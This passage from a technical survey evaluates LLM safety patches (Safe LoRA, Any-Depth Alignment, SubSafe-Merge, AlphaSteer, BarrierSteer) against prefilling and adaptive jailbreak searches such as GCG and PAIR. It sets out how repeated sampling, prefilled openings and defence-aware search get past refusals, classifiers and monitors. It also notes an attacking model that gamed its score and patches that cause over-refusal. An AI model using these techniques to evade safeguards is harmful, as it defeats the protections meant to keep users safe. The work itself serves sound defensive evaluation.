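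By a rough calculation, Safe LoRA seems to have halved the number of harmful openings while barely changing the model's tendency to continue them. A plain request leads to a harmful answer only if the model opens harmfully and then continues. If it continues its own openings as readily as prefilled ones, dividing the rate of harmful answers to plain requests by the rate with prefilling estimates how often it opens harmfully. The estimate is 3% for the original model, 33% after fine-tuning, 15% after Safe LoRA and 5% after the curvature-aware repair. The assumption is crude because it treats all prompts alike and the model's own openings may differ from the prefilled ones.

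Safe LoRA may do worse on later tokens because it undoes only part of the fine-tuning. The aligned original has a strong bias toward refusal at the first token, so restoring part of that bias may be enough to bring the refusal back. The original's bias is weaker later in the answer, and restoring only part of it could easily leave too little to matter. These experiments did not test this explanation directly. If it is right, averaging the fine-tuned weights with those of the aligned original should also do worse on later tokens, though perhaps to a different degree.

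SaLoRA, which protects safety by restricting fine-tuning, preserved 72% of the safety at stake on plain requests but only 29% under prefilling. Vaccine, which hardens the model before fine-tuning, preserved about the same small share in both tests, 17% on plain requests and 21% under prefilling.

The last row of the table shows that the fine-tuned model could still regain the original's token depth. The method in that row trains the model on harmful answers that have already begun, so it works directly on the positions that prefilling exposes. In both tests it recovered slightly more than fine-tuning had removed, but the original model's safety was itself shallow.

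On plain requests, the curvature-aware repair also did well on the other two models, cutting harmful answers from 24.7% to 1.5% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 21.4% to zero in Llama-2-7B. Safe LoRA also reached zero on Llama-2-7B. The repair did little harm to the models' skills. On Llama-3.1-8B, the loss on Dolly rose from 1.2 to 1.3, still below the 1.9 measured before fine-tuning, and the score on school mathematics rose from 72.4% to 76.5%.

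### Checking again partway through the answer

*Any-Depth Alignment* reinserts the marker for the assistant's turn partway through an answer. This gets much better results under prefilling without changing any weights.

In the training-free version, the system copies the unfinished answer at regular intervals, for example every 100 tokens. It adds the marker to the copy and lets the model generate up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the system returns the refusal and stops. Otherwise it discards the copy and continues the original answer. Checking every 100 tokens adds at most about a fifth to the number of tokens generated, but up to 100 tokens of harmful text can reach the user before the next check.

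This raised Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate to more than 95%, even with 500 tokens prefilled. The refusal rate also exceeded 95% on most of the well-aligned open models, whatever the length of the prefill. The check worked less well on a small DeepSeek model with weaker safety training. That is a concern for anyone who wants to use it as a repair, because it can only bring out refusals the model can still produce, and fine-tuning damages that ability.

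A second version replaces the trial continuation with a probe that reads the model's activations at the inserted marker. The team trained the probe once for each model, on about 30,000 conversations cut off at many points. It stopped nearly 100% of harmful answers at every length up to 2,500 tokens, including the DeepSeek model's. *Any-Depth Alignment* reports that the probe still works after harmless or adversarial fine-tuning, so it could protect a weakened model.

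The two versions support different conclusions about depth. In the first, the model itself refuses, which shows that a shallow habit of refusing can protect a long answer if the system gives the model repeated chances to refuse. The second is effectively a monitor that shares the model's computation. A separate safety classifier from IBM did almost as well on Gemma-2-9B, catching 96% to 99.6% of harmful answers with 500 tokens prefilled. The monitor and the classifier both guard the model without repairing it, as HyperSafe does.

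### Refusals that begin and then give way

Steering might also extend safety past the opening, because it can act on every token. Bosco and Srinivasan report that their detector-triggered steering cut the success rate of an attack they call prefix injection from 98.2% to 3.3% over 600 prompts. They tested it on Falcon-Mamba-7B, which uses a recurrent update in place of attention.

The attacker in this study controls only the prompt, so prefix injection evidently asks for a compliant opening and leaves the model to generate every token of the answer. Steering can therefore still prevent that opening. Despite its name, prefix injection is not a prefilling attack, in which the opening is already in place before the model starts generating.

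The result also depends on reading only the first 64 tokens of each answer. When Bosco and Srinivasan extended the answers to 256 tokens, they found no steering strength that both stopped the attack and left the text readable. The coherent share below is the proportion of answers that passed an automatic check for repetitive or degenerate text.

| Steering strength | Attack success at 256 tokens | Coherent answers |
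|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 99.5% |
| 1 | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| 2 | 98.0% | 99.5% |
| 4 (the strength chosen at 64 tokens) | 17.5% | 10.5% |
| 6 | 48.5% | 0.0% |

Some refusals failed even within 64 tokens. In another attack, which asks the model to play a character, 169 of 200 steered answers opened with a refusal or disclaimer, compared with 13 without steering. In 28 of those 169, the model then openly returned to the harmful request. The attack still succeeded 30% of the time at 64 tokens and 55% at 256. This contradicts Kao and colleagues' assumption that a model that starts to refuse will always keep refusing. A patch can therefore be shallow either because it lets the model continue a harmful opening or because it produces a refusal that doesn't last.

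Checking only the opening of an answer will miss such reversals. Bosco and Srinivasan ran into this problem when they removed a refusal direction from another model, RWKV-6. They measured an attack success rate of 28.3% when they searched the first 200 characters for refusal phrases, and 54.7% when they used a model to judge the full answers.

The stock refusal that matched steering in the shorter tests can't give way later in the answer, because it is a fixed message.

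The study didn't test gated steering against real prefilling, so we don't know whether it would still work. The closest evidence is Kwon's experiment on a much smaller model, where steering throughout a prefilled answer restored refusals only about half the time.

### Who can write the start of an answer

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can prefill its answers and leave out any detector, steering vector or mid-answer check. Safe LoRA's 16% is therefore more relevant to people who publish models than the near-perfect scores of *Any-Depth Alignment*.

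For a hosted model, the provider decides whether users may supply the start of an answer. In 2024 Qi and colleagues noted that Anthropic offered this feature for its Claude models to give customers more control over the output. *Any-Depth Alignment* also used prefilled answers to test Claude Sonnet 4. A provider can withdraw or restrict the feature, and it can run checks that users cannot switch off.

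Shallow safety can still fail when that route is closed. Qi and colleagues point out that if only the first few tokens hold back a harmful answer, drawing many answers to the same request with varied sampling settings will sometimes produce a compliant opening by chance. Automated searches for harmful prompts exploit the same weakness. Many look for wording that makes an agreeable first phrase likely and rely on the model to continue, because optimising a complete harmful answer would be difficult.

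## What makes an attack adaptive, and how weak tests mislead

An attack is adaptive if the attacker uses the model's responses to decide what to try next. Tests without such an attacker have often made defences look far safer than they are. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences, most of whose developers had reported attack success rates near zero. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. None of these defences used merging or steering, so the study is a reason to test patches against adaptive attacks, but it doesn't show how well they would hold up.

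### Four levels of test

| Level | What the attacker does | What the attacker sees |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | Puts each harmful request to the model as written | Nothing that affects the next prompt |
| Fixed jailbreak templates | Wraps each request in wordings that have worked on other models | At most the text of the answers, to pick the worst one |
| Generic search | Runs a standard search algorithm against the defended model | Text, output scores, or weights and gradients, depending on the algorithm |
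| Defence-aware search | Designs the search around the defence and gives it a large budget | The same, plus how the defence works |

Only generic and defence-aware searches are adaptive. Ma and colleagues make the same distinction, treating their set of jailbreak templates as a harder test than a single prompt but not as an adaptive attack.

An attacker who sees only text learns whether an attempt worked and how the model phrased any refusal. Output scores show the probability the model gave each possible next token, so the attacker can tell when a failed attempt came close. With the weights, the attacker can also compute gradients, which show how changing the input would change any value the model computes. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has all of this access. But more access doesn't make an attack more adaptive, and a person who reads refusals and thinks about them may adapt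 better than a program with gradients.

Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) is the standard attack for someone who has the weights. It adds a string of tokens s to a harmful request x and keeps swapping tokens, guided by gradients, to reduce

−log P(y | x, s),

where y is an agreeable opening to the answer. PAIR needs only text: a second language model rewrites the request, reads the reply and a judge's verdict, and tries again. Reinforcement learning also trains the attacking model, so that it becomes more likely to write the kinds of prompt that have scored well. In human red-teaming, people look for weaknesses by trial and error.

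### Twelve defences under stronger attack

Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attack: gradient search, reinforcement learning, human red-teaming, and an evolutionary search in which a language model keeps varying the most promising prompts. For each defence, they chose the attacks they thought most likely to work and checked the successes by hand.

| Kind of defence | Number tested | Success of the adaptive attacks |
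|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | 3 | 95% or more |
| Training on examples of attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| A separate classifier that filters text | 4 | 71% for one, about 90% or more for the others |
| A hidden check that the attacker is assumed not to know | 2 | 95% for one, and the other failed in every trial |

Fixed attacks had given much lower rates, as low as 1% on a static benchmark for two of the prompting defences and 2% for one of the trained defences. The benchmarks differ from defence to defence, so the new figures don't show which defence is best.

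Knowing the defence's design raised the search's success rate against MELON, one of the defences with a hidden check, from 76% to 95% on a Llama model. Most of the attack's success therefore came from the search itself.

Some models resisted attack better than the headline result. Against OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini with no added defence, fixed attacks succeeded 0% of the time and search succeeded 75% of the time. Adding defences lowered the search's success rate to as little as 47%. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would overcome this resistance, but they did not show it. The filter with the 71% rate also cut the share of ordinary tasks that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%.

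People were the strongest attackers. In a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, they broke all 29 scenarios that the search also attempted, while the search broke 69%. The comparison favours the humans, because the team counted a scenario as broken if any participant succeeded but ran the search only once. The best participant who tried all 29 broke 75%. A defence that people eventually break can still slow them down. Against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it.

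### What carries over to patches

Ten of the twelve defences were tested against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads on a user's behalf, such as an email. Only two were tested against the harmful requests that safety patches are meant to handle. One was an optimised protective prompt, which failed 98% of the time. The other, Circuit Breakers, trains a model to divert its internal representations when harmful content begins to form. Of the twelve, it is the most similar to a steering patch, and the reinforcement-learning attack succeeded against it every time.

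Unlike a patch, Circuit Breakers requires training. It was also designed to make a model more robust than ordinary alignment does, whereas a patch only has to restore the safety that fine-tuning removed. The 100% figure therefore can't be used as an estimate for patches, but it is another reason to distrust a near-zero rate on fixed prompts.

An attack that breaks the original aligned model almost every time can't be used to measure how much safety a patch restores. A fair test would run the same attack on the original, weakened and patched models at several search budgets, including some small enough that the attack usually fails on the original.

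How much an attacker needs to know about a patch probably depends on the kind of patch. A merged model is a set of weights, so a generic gradient search on those weights accounts for everything the patch changed. If a search against a steered model computes its gradients without the steering step or its detector, it is optimized for a different system from the one being tested, and its failure would be little evidence that the patch is robust.

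Even a test that its designers call adaptive can be too weak. JBShield monitors a model's activations for signs of a jailbreak and can steer them in response. Its developers reported a 0% success rate for adaptive attacks. But when Derya and Sunar (2026) designed a search around the defence in *Revisiting JBShield*, up to 53% of the resulting attack prompts beat the detector and up to 31% beat the steering.

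### Judges that miscount

A judge that only searches for refusal phrases, such as the list of 30 in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026), can overcount or undercount successful attacks, sometimes by a lot. In *Efficient and Stealthy Jailbreak Attacks via Adversarial Prompt Distillation* (2025), the same attack on GPT-4 succeeded 96.4% of the time when judged by keywords and 69.2% when a language model judged whether the answers were harmful. *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025) points out that refusal wording also varies from model to model, so any fixed list suits some models better than others. Steering patches are especially hard to judge this way, because a steered model may open with a listed phrase and then comply.

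Model judges read the whole answer, and on a broad sample the better ones usually agree with people. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automatic judges with human labels. On 400 answers, the best judge agreed with people 92.3% of the time and the widely used HarmBench classifier 88.3%. On 330 harder answers, none of them an outright refusal, one judge was right about only 64.7% of the attacks it labelled successful. Ma and colleagues used two judges. One agreed well with human labels (Cohen's kappa of 0.78), while the other agreed only moderately (0.42) and gave success rates 10 to 40 points higher. The team therefore counted an attack as successful only if both judges did.

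*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much lower accuracy. Measured against human labels for 6,642 answers to attacks, four judges did little better than chance. On Llama-3.1-8B's answers to plain harmful requests, the HarmBench classifier was right only 45% of the time. This is compatible with Mu's result because the researchers labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which removed the easy refusals, and then balanced harmful and harmless answers. A judge can be right nine times in ten overall and still be unreliable on the answers that decide whether an attack worked.

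Judge errors can also create differences between equally safe models. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the expected result as

measured ASR = t × a + f × (1 − a),

where a is the true rate of harmful answers, t is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and f is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. In their example, two models both give harmful answers half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the measured rates are 60% and 46%. This happens if the judge has t = 0.90 and f = 0.30 on one model, and t = 0.76 and f = 0.16 on the other.

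The recovered share is less sensitive to these errors than the rates themselves. If t and f are the same for the original, weakened and patched models, they cancel out of the ratio, and the share is correct even though all three rates are wrong. But t and f may differ if a patch changes how the model writes. The judge may misclassify vague, repetitive or heavily qualified answers more often than the original model's clear refusals, and the share then partly reflects those extra errors.

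### What fifty prompts can show

Adaptive tests tend to be small because search takes a lot of computation. Nasr and colleagues report that the original GCG tries 512 candidates at each of 500 steps. That is 256,000 candidates for one harmful request, or 12.8 million for a test with 50 requests.

Suppose a search succeeds on 18 of 50 requests, an ASR of 36%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, give the usual standard error of a proportion p from n trials:

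√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.36 × 0.64/50) = 0.068.

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of 13 points, so the interval runs from 23% to 49%. For small samples they prefer an alternative such as the Wilson interval,

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96, which runs from 24% to 50%. Either way, the data fit a model that fails a quarter of the time about as well as one that fails half the time. Narrowing the margin to 5 points would take roughly 350 requests.

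The choice of formula matters more when an attack never succeeds. With 0 successes in 50 attempts, the usual formula gives a margin of error of zero, as if the test had proved that the attack could never succeed, while the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 7%.

Comparisons between models are less certain still. If the search breaks a weakened model on 24 of 50 requests and the patched model on 18, the difference is 12 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 19 points if the two sets of requests are unrelated. Such a test can't show that the patch helped. Using the same 50 requests for both models can reduce the margin. It falls to about 9 points if the patched model resists six requests that broke the weakened one and fails on no new ones.

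These intervals account only for uncertainty from the choice of requests. Nasr and colleagues also saw large differences between repeated runs of their search, and a single run per request can't measure that variation.

### Counting the best of many attempts

An attack that may try many times will succeed more often even if no single attempt is any better. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

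1 − (1 − p)^K.

Chouldechova and colleagues apply this to a published comparison in which one attack had 392 attempts per request and GCG had one. An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once in 392 attempts 98% of the time.

They then tested repetition alone as an attack. They gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 160 plain requests, drew 50 answers to each with highly random sampling, and counted a request as broken if any answer was harmful. The ASR was 83%. An earlier published study had reported 31% for the same requests with one answer each, though it used a different judge. Many elaborate jailbreaks in that study had scored below 60% on this model with about 50 attempts.

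Part of the 31% may not reflect unsafe behaviour. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests about political activities and found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in only one case. A patch that made the model refuse all ten would appear to improve safety.

Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, independently each time, then 392 attempts will produce at least one false alarm for 98% of requests, even if the model never answers harmfully. Real errors are not independent, so the effect is probably smaller, but *A Coin Flip for Safety* found it in practice. In one of its comparisons, Best-of-N, an attack that makes many slightly altered attempts and keeps the one a judge rates worst, had the highest ASR before correction for the judge's false alarms and the lowest afterward.

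A test that allows many attempts is still fair, because real attackers can try again too. Testers have to make the same number of attempts on the original, weakened and patched models, and report that number with the result.

### When the attack or the model is too weak to produce a failure

A low ASR may only mean that the search went badly. One of Ma and colleagues' merged models, based on Google's Gemma-2-9B, gave harmful answers to 4% of requests under GCG but to 60% under fixed templates, so an adaptive attack can be weaker than a fixed one. A useful check is to run the attack on the weakened model first, since an attack that fails there can't be used to measure what a patch restored.

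Automated attacks can also learn to raise their score without testing the defence. In one of Nasr and colleagues' experiments, the attacking model was supposed to make its target print a chosen phrase. It learned to repeat a string many times, which made the target likely to echo it. This earned a high score but showed only that language models tend to repeat text in their input.

The opposite problem is a model that has become too incapable to do harm. In *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) criticise developers who measured a defended model's ability only by comparing it with an undefended model, because both may be poor. Using tasks with known answers, Jia and colleagues found that two trained defences had considerably reduced their models' general ability. The same developers had often tested safety with a single injected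 instruction.

The same applies to a patched model that only matches the weakened model's skills, because fine-tuning may already have damaged the weakened model's skills. Ma and colleagues guard against this by listing each merged model's mathematics score next to its ASR.

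## How patched models fare against adaptive prompts

Some patched models that do well on fixed prompts fail when an attacker searches for more effective ones. Fixed-prompt scores don't predict which models will fail. Among merged models, most of the difference comes from the original aligned model. Among steered models, whether they fail depends on the model, the steering strength and the kind of search.

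### Equal scores on fixed prompts, unequal results under search

In August 2026 Ma and colleagues released SkillSafe-Bench, which they describe as the first controlled study of adaptive attacks on harmlessly merged models. The merges add skills to safety-trained models rather than repair their safety, but they use the same arithmetic as many weight patches. The results therefore show how that arithmetic affects a model's resistance to prompts found by search.

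The team started with three chat models: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. For each, they used two task vectors, one from a copy fine-tuned on mathematics and one from a public "uncensored" copy whose makers had removed its refusals. Four merging methods and five strengths gave 120 merged models, all of which the team tested on 400 fixed harmful prompts and on school mathematics. The merging method changed the attack success rate (ASR) by at most 3.5 percentage points.

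They then ran GCG, the standard gradient search, against some of these models, with 100 steps for each of 50 requests chosen at random from the 400. GCG is a generic search, the third of the four test levels. Each cell below gives the ASR on those 50 requests, first as written and then under GCG. λ is the strength at which the merge adds the task vector.

| Merged in | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
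|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the original) | 24% → 48% | 20% → 22% | 50% → 50% |
| Mathematics, λ = 0.2 | 24% → 38% | 8% → 6% | 54% → 58% |
| Mathematics, λ = 0.6 | 10% → 28% | 6% → 12% | 64% → 54% |
| Mathematics, λ = 1.0 | 12% → 36% | 4% → 10% | 58% → 56% |
| Uncensored, λ = 0.6 | 52% → 54% | 30% → 34% | 58% → 68% |

GCG revealed a difference in safety between the patched Qwen and Llama models that a static test alone would have missed. On all 400 fixed prompts, the mathematics merges at λ = 0.6 had similar ASRs, 10% for Qwen and 8% for Llama. Across the top four rows, GCG raised ASR by an average of 20 points on Qwen and 3 on Llama. With 500 steps instead of 100, it succeeded on 40% of requests to the mathematics-merged Qwen and 12% of those to the mathematics-merged Llama.

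The Qwen result is unlikely to be due to chance, although the tests used only fifty requests. Both tests used the same requests, so the team could compare them one by one. Over Qwen's mathematics merges alone, the increase was 17 points, with a 95% interval from 9 to 25. Qwen was also more vulnerable than Llama to other attacks. The best of six fixed jailbreak templates succeeded on 66% to 76% of requests to Qwen's mathematics merges and 22% to 24% of those to Llama's. PAIR, with a small attacking model, succeeded on 16% and 8%, respectively.

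Most of this fragility was present before merging. Unmerged Qwen was easier to break with GCG than any of its mathematics merges, and the templates broke it 76% of the time. Gemma-2-9B is the clearest case. Its ASR on fixed prompts was 2% both before and after a mathematics merge, the lowest of the six originals in the study, yet the templates broke the original 64% of the time and the merged model 60%. Phi-4-mini had a higher ASR on fixed prompts before merging, 12%, but the templates raised it only to 16%. Merging may have added some fragility in one case. The templates broke Qwen2.5-14B on 54% of requests before merging and 70% after, but the difference is only eight requests.

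The apparent safety gain from adding mathematics is probably not real. Ma and colleagues attribute most of it to their judges. Thirteen of the 50 requests ask for copyrighted text, and the judges marked about a fifth of the answers to these as harmful, but the benchmark's official check for verbatim copying flagged none. Excluding these requests raises GCG's effect on Qwen's mathematics merges from 17 to 25 points.

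The paper concludes that static safety doesn't predict robustness. This is right when the attack success rate on static tests is low, but too strong when it is high. Mistral gave harmful answers to half of the plain requests, so an attacker wouldn't need to search for an adaptive prompt. Static tests can therefore identify some unsafe models, even though passing one doesn't show that a model is safe.

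Given these results, even a perfect repair would not stop every attack. If a patch returned a damaged Qwen exactly to its original weights, a 100-step search would still break it on about half of the requests. A perfectly repaired Llama would still have an ASR of about 22%.

### SubSafe-Merge and the recovered share under search

Ma and colleagues also built a patch, SubSafe-Merge, which removes the part of a task vector that reduces refusals before adding the rest:

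M = A + λ(I − BBᵀ)D.

A is the aligned original, D is the task vector and I is the identity matrix. To get B, the team started with a public "abliterated" copy of the original, which has the refusal direction removed from its weights. They subtracted the copy's weights from the original's and kept the strongest output directions of the difference in each layer, usually eight. Multiplying D by I − BBᵀ removes the part of D along those directions. In the toy model of safety and skill, this kind of projection gave a perfect repair.

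The main test merged the uncensored copy into each original model at λ = 0.6, with and without the projection. The merge without the projection stands in for the weakened model, and the merge with it is the patched model.

| Model and test | Original | Plain merge | SubSafe-Merge | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, fixed prompts | 19.5% | 46.0% | 18.2% | 105% |
| Qwen, GCG | 48% | 54% | 36% | 300% |
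| Llama, fixed prompts | 17.0% | 30.7% | 18.0% | 93% |
| Llama, GCG | 22% | 34% | 16% | 150% |
| Mistral, fixed prompts | 48.3% | 59.0% | 48.0% | 103% |
| Mistral, GCG | 50% | 68% | 66% | 11% |

For Mistral the shares are

fixed prompts: (0.590 − 0.480) / (0.590 − 0.483) = 103%

GCG: (0.68 − 0.66) / (0.68 − 0.50) = 11%.

By the measured rates, the patch restored all of Mistral's lost safety on plain requests and almost none of it against GCG's search, but the GCG rates come from only 50 requests. GCG broke the original model on 25, the plain merge on 34 and the patched model on 33, so the patch recovered one of the nine lost requests. Recovering two more would have tripled that share. If the sets of requests were unrelated, the 18-point loss from merging would have a margin of error of about 19 points, so these rates alone can't establish that merging reduced safety against GCG. The 300%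 recovery for Qwen is even weaker evidence, because its denominator is three requests.

Another reason for caution is that the uncensored copies were made with the same recipe as the abliterated ones that supplied B. About 99% of each task vector's squared length lay in the directions that the projection deletes, so less than a tenth of the vector's length remained. SubSafe-Merge therefore removed nearly everything the merge had added and left weights almost identical to the original model's. Such models should match the original on any test, and all three did on fixed prompts.

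Under GCG, patched Qwen scored 12 points below its original and patched Mistral scored 16 points above. The patched and original weights are so similar that both differences could easily come from the search, which may take a different path after a tiny change to the model. Mistral's 11% is therefore weak evidence that this repair failed under search, but it is a warning that a repair can look complete on fixed prompts and still fail under search.

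The patch also left mathematics scores almost unchanged, with Qwen's staying at 80%. This is limited evidence that the projection preserves new skills, because the uncensored copy had none for it to damage. Better evidence is that only about 0.1% of the squared length of the task vectors for mathematics, programming, medicine, finance and law lay in the deleted directions, so the projection should leave such skills almost untouched.

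### Can a patched model be more robust than its original?

Ma and colleagues explain the Mistral result by saying that a model can't be more robust to adaptive attack than the base it came from. That would explain why the patched model's ASR under GCG didn't fall below the original's 50%, but not why it was as high as 66%. Their paired comparison of the two models leaves some doubt about whether the difference is real (p = 0.07).

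The patched Qwen had a lower ASR than the original, 36% against 48%, which seems to contradict the claim. Ma and colleagues attribute results of this kind to noise and weak searches, and they are probably right about this patch, since the difference is only 18 requests against 24, well within chance. Under the jailbreak templates, both models had an ASR of 76%. Crescendo, the multi-turn attack, succeeded 20% of the time against the original and 16% against the patched model, but the attacker was a small model, and 20% was the lowest ASR of any attack on the original Qwen.

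The comparison with SafeMERGE supports the same point. The published SafeMERGE blends a separately trained safe model into layers that look damaged. Ma and colleagues' version uses no safe model. It cancels the update to a weight matrix if enough of that update lies in the deleted directions. On Qwen, it cancelled the updates to 57 of 339 matrices.

| Qwen with the uncensored merge | Fixed prompts | GCG | Templates | School mathematics |
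|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.5% | 48% | 76% | 80% |
| No patch | 46.0% | 54% | 72% | 80% |
| SubSafe-Merge | 18.2% | 36% | 76% | 80% |
| SafeMERGE, simplified | 16.5% | 24% | 74% | 81% |

SafeMERGE had an apparent advantage only under GCG, where its ASR was half the original model's and well below SubSafe-Merge's, though a paired test of the two patches gave p = 0.24. Under the templates, all four models scored within two requests of one another. Ma and colleagues suggest that cancelling whole matrices made the model harder for a 100-step search to optimise against, without making it safer. Testing the patch with GCG alone would have led to the wrong conclusion, even though GCG is the more adaptive attack.

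A patch can add safety that the original model never had. For example, the recovery training that Qi and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-Chat roughly halved the success rate of attack prompts found by search. That method requires training, but a merge could bring in a model already trained that way. It is reasonable to expect a projection like SubSafe-Merge to make a model no safer than the original, because it only deletes part of an update and has no other source of safety.

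### Damage the projection cannot see

SubSafe-Merge depends on the safety damage lying in the directions it deletes. Its developers tested this by merging other weakened models (donors) into Qwen, again at λ = 0.6. Overlap is the share of a donor's task vector, by squared length, that lies in the deleted directions. Each result gives ASR before and after the projection.

| Donor | Overlap | Fixed prompts | GCG |
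|---|---|---|---|
| Abliterated, same recipe | 99% | 46% → 18% | 54% → 36% |
| Abliterated, different recipe | 32% | 62% → 42% | 50% → 54% |
| Trained to stop refusing | 0.1% | 47% → 45% | 62% → 60% |

The original Qwen had an ASR of 20% on fixed prompts and 48% under GCG. For the last donor, the recovered share is close to zero in both cases, at 7% on fixed prompts and 14% under GCG. This donor was as dangerous as the first, with an ASR of 63% before merging, but ordinary training had removed its refusals in a way that barely showed in the deleted directions, so its task vector looked as harmless by this measure as one for mathematics.

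The same thing happened with a model fine-tuned on Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. This case most closely resembles the damage that honest developers need to repair. The merge raised ASR on fixed prompts from 20% to 28%, and it was 29% after the projection. The overlap was only 3.4%. Under GCG, the plain and projected merges both stayed close to the original model's rate.

SubSafe-Merge can undo one known way of removing refusals, as its developers acknowledge. They also tried to predict the increase in attack success rate under adaptive attack from the geometry of the weights, but found no reliable relationship. Based on these results, a developer would have to run an adaptive prompt search on a repaired model to find out whether it withstands one.

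### EnchTable and the ten jailbreak methods

EnchTable, the scaled safety vector, has been tested against a broader range of jailbreaks than the other repairs. Wu and colleagues report that it withstood both static and dynamic jailbreaks better than the safety-trained models that vendors release. Only the dynamic methods count as adaptive, and they amount to generic search because all ten methods were already published and none was designed to attack EnchTable.

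That level is a fair test for a weight patch, which adds no detector or extra code for an attacker to target.

If the vendor's model counts as the aligned original, a patched model that is safer than it under jailbreaks has a recovered share above 100% there, not just on plain requests. This would be remarkable for a vector derived from the vendor's own safety training. But a model fine-tuned for programming or medicine may also be worse at following the elaborate instructions in many jailbreaks, which would lower its unsafe rate without any improvement in refusal. Testing it on harmless requests wrapped in the same jailbreaks would distinguish weaker instruction-following from stronger refusal.

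### AlphaSteer under gradient search

Most steering experiments start from ordinary aligned models, which have no lost safety to recover. These experiments therefore measure how much robustness steering adds.

Sheng and colleagues ran GCG against three versions of Llama-3.1-8B: the unsteered model, the model with a fixed refusal vector, and the model with AlphaSteer, whose steering depends on the activation. The attacker had full access to the steering method and was allowed 200 steps. The table compares the results with those from the main static test, which used GCG prompts prepared in advance.

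| Llama-3.1-8B | Refused, prepared GCG prompts | Refused, live GCG search | Loss at the end of the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 58% | 57.5% | 1.28 |
| Fixed vector | 100% | 79.5% | 1.55 |
| AlphaSteer | 97% | 95.5% | 1.78 |

The fixed vector stopped every prepared prompt but failed on about a fifth of them once the search ran against the steered model. This fits the idea that a fixed vector adds a constant margin, which an attacker can overcome by changing the prompt enough. Even this margin made Llama refuse 96% of harmless questions that sound alarming. AlphaSteer lost only 1.5 points under the search and caused almost none of this over-refusal.

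The comparison also shows why an attack's name isn't enough to determine whether a test is adaptive. GCG and PAIR search for prompts, but those prompts become a fixed set when someone replays them against a different system. AlphaSteer's static test of seven attacks included both GCG and PAIR.

The loss measures how unlikely the model still is to produce the agreeable opening that GCG targets. If Sheng and colleagues averaged it over tokens, as is usual, the typical probability of each token in the opening was about 28% in the unsteered model and 17% with AlphaSteer. That gap isn't large, and a longer search might narrow it. They tested only one model this way and don't give the number of requests. The percentages would fit 200, in which case the 95% interval for AlphaSteer's ASR runs from about 2% to 8%.

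Sheng and colleagues call this an adaptive white-box attack, but it used GCG's standard objective, so it belongs with the generic searches. A defence-aware attack would also reward prompts that trigger little correction, since AlphaSteer's correction shrinks when a harmful prompt's activations resemble those of a harmless one. The 95.5% is good evidence that AlphaSteer withstands searches that don't exploit this weakness, but there is no measurement for attacks that do.

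### BarrierSteer's results depend on the model

Tran and colleagues tested BarrierSteer, which corrects each token at a learned boundary, with a published adaptive attack that optimises its prompts against the defended model. Their training data included the nine attacks from their static test, but they held this one out. The next table gives their main results and adds a column for a weaker steering strength, α = 0.01.

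| Model | Static ASR, steered | Adaptive ASR, unsteered | Adaptive ASR, steered | Adaptive ASR, α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0% | 70% | 53.0% | 73.0% |
| Ministral-8B | 0.8% | 74% | 19.6% | 61.3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.3% | 72% | 1.6% | 18.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.7% | 62% | 24.8% | 24.8% |

The four steered models perform almost identically on the static test, but the adaptive attack's success rate ranges from 1.6% to 53% across them. SkillSafe-Bench showed the same pattern with an unrelated kind of patch.

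The fall in Llama-2's ASR from 72% to 1.6% is far too large to be chance, even if the test used only 50 requests, as the rounded rates suggest. It also disproves the general form of Ma and colleagues' claim, because the patched model is much more robust to this attack than the original. A written reminder to behave responsibly did about as well, with an ASR of 2%, but it made Llama-2 refuse 68% of harmless questions that sound alarming, compared with 43% with BarrierSteer and 42% for the unsteered model.

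By contrast, BarrierSteer's static ASR on Gemma was zero at every strength tested from α = 0.01 upwards, while its adaptive ASR stayed between 53% and 73%. Steering harder didn't help, and at the highest strength the adaptive ASR was 67%. The best figure, 53%, has a standard deviation of 23 points across training runs, so two developers who followed the same recipe could end up with very different protection. Removing a fixed direction from Gemma's activations gave a lower adaptive ASR, 32%, but a higher static one, so a developer who compared the two methods only on the static test would have chosen the one that was weaker against the adaptive attack. Removing the direction also cut the mathematics score from 74% to 50%.

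The headline figures in the table match the paper's results at two different patch strengths, α = 0.1 for Gemma, Ministral and Llama-2 and α = 0.01 for Qwen2. At 0.01, the patch had no effect on Gemma and little on Ministral. Using 0.1 for Qwen2 as well would cut its adaptive ASR to 12.7% but raise its refusal rate on alarming but harmless questions from 28% to 60%.

The attack is a generic search that wasn't designed around BarrierSteer's boundary. BarrierSteer does nothing while its learned score is positive, so an attacker who knew the method would look for harmful answers with positive scores. The Gemma results suggest that even this generic search can find such answers, or at least ones that the correction fails to stop.

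### CounterSteer and instructions hidden in data

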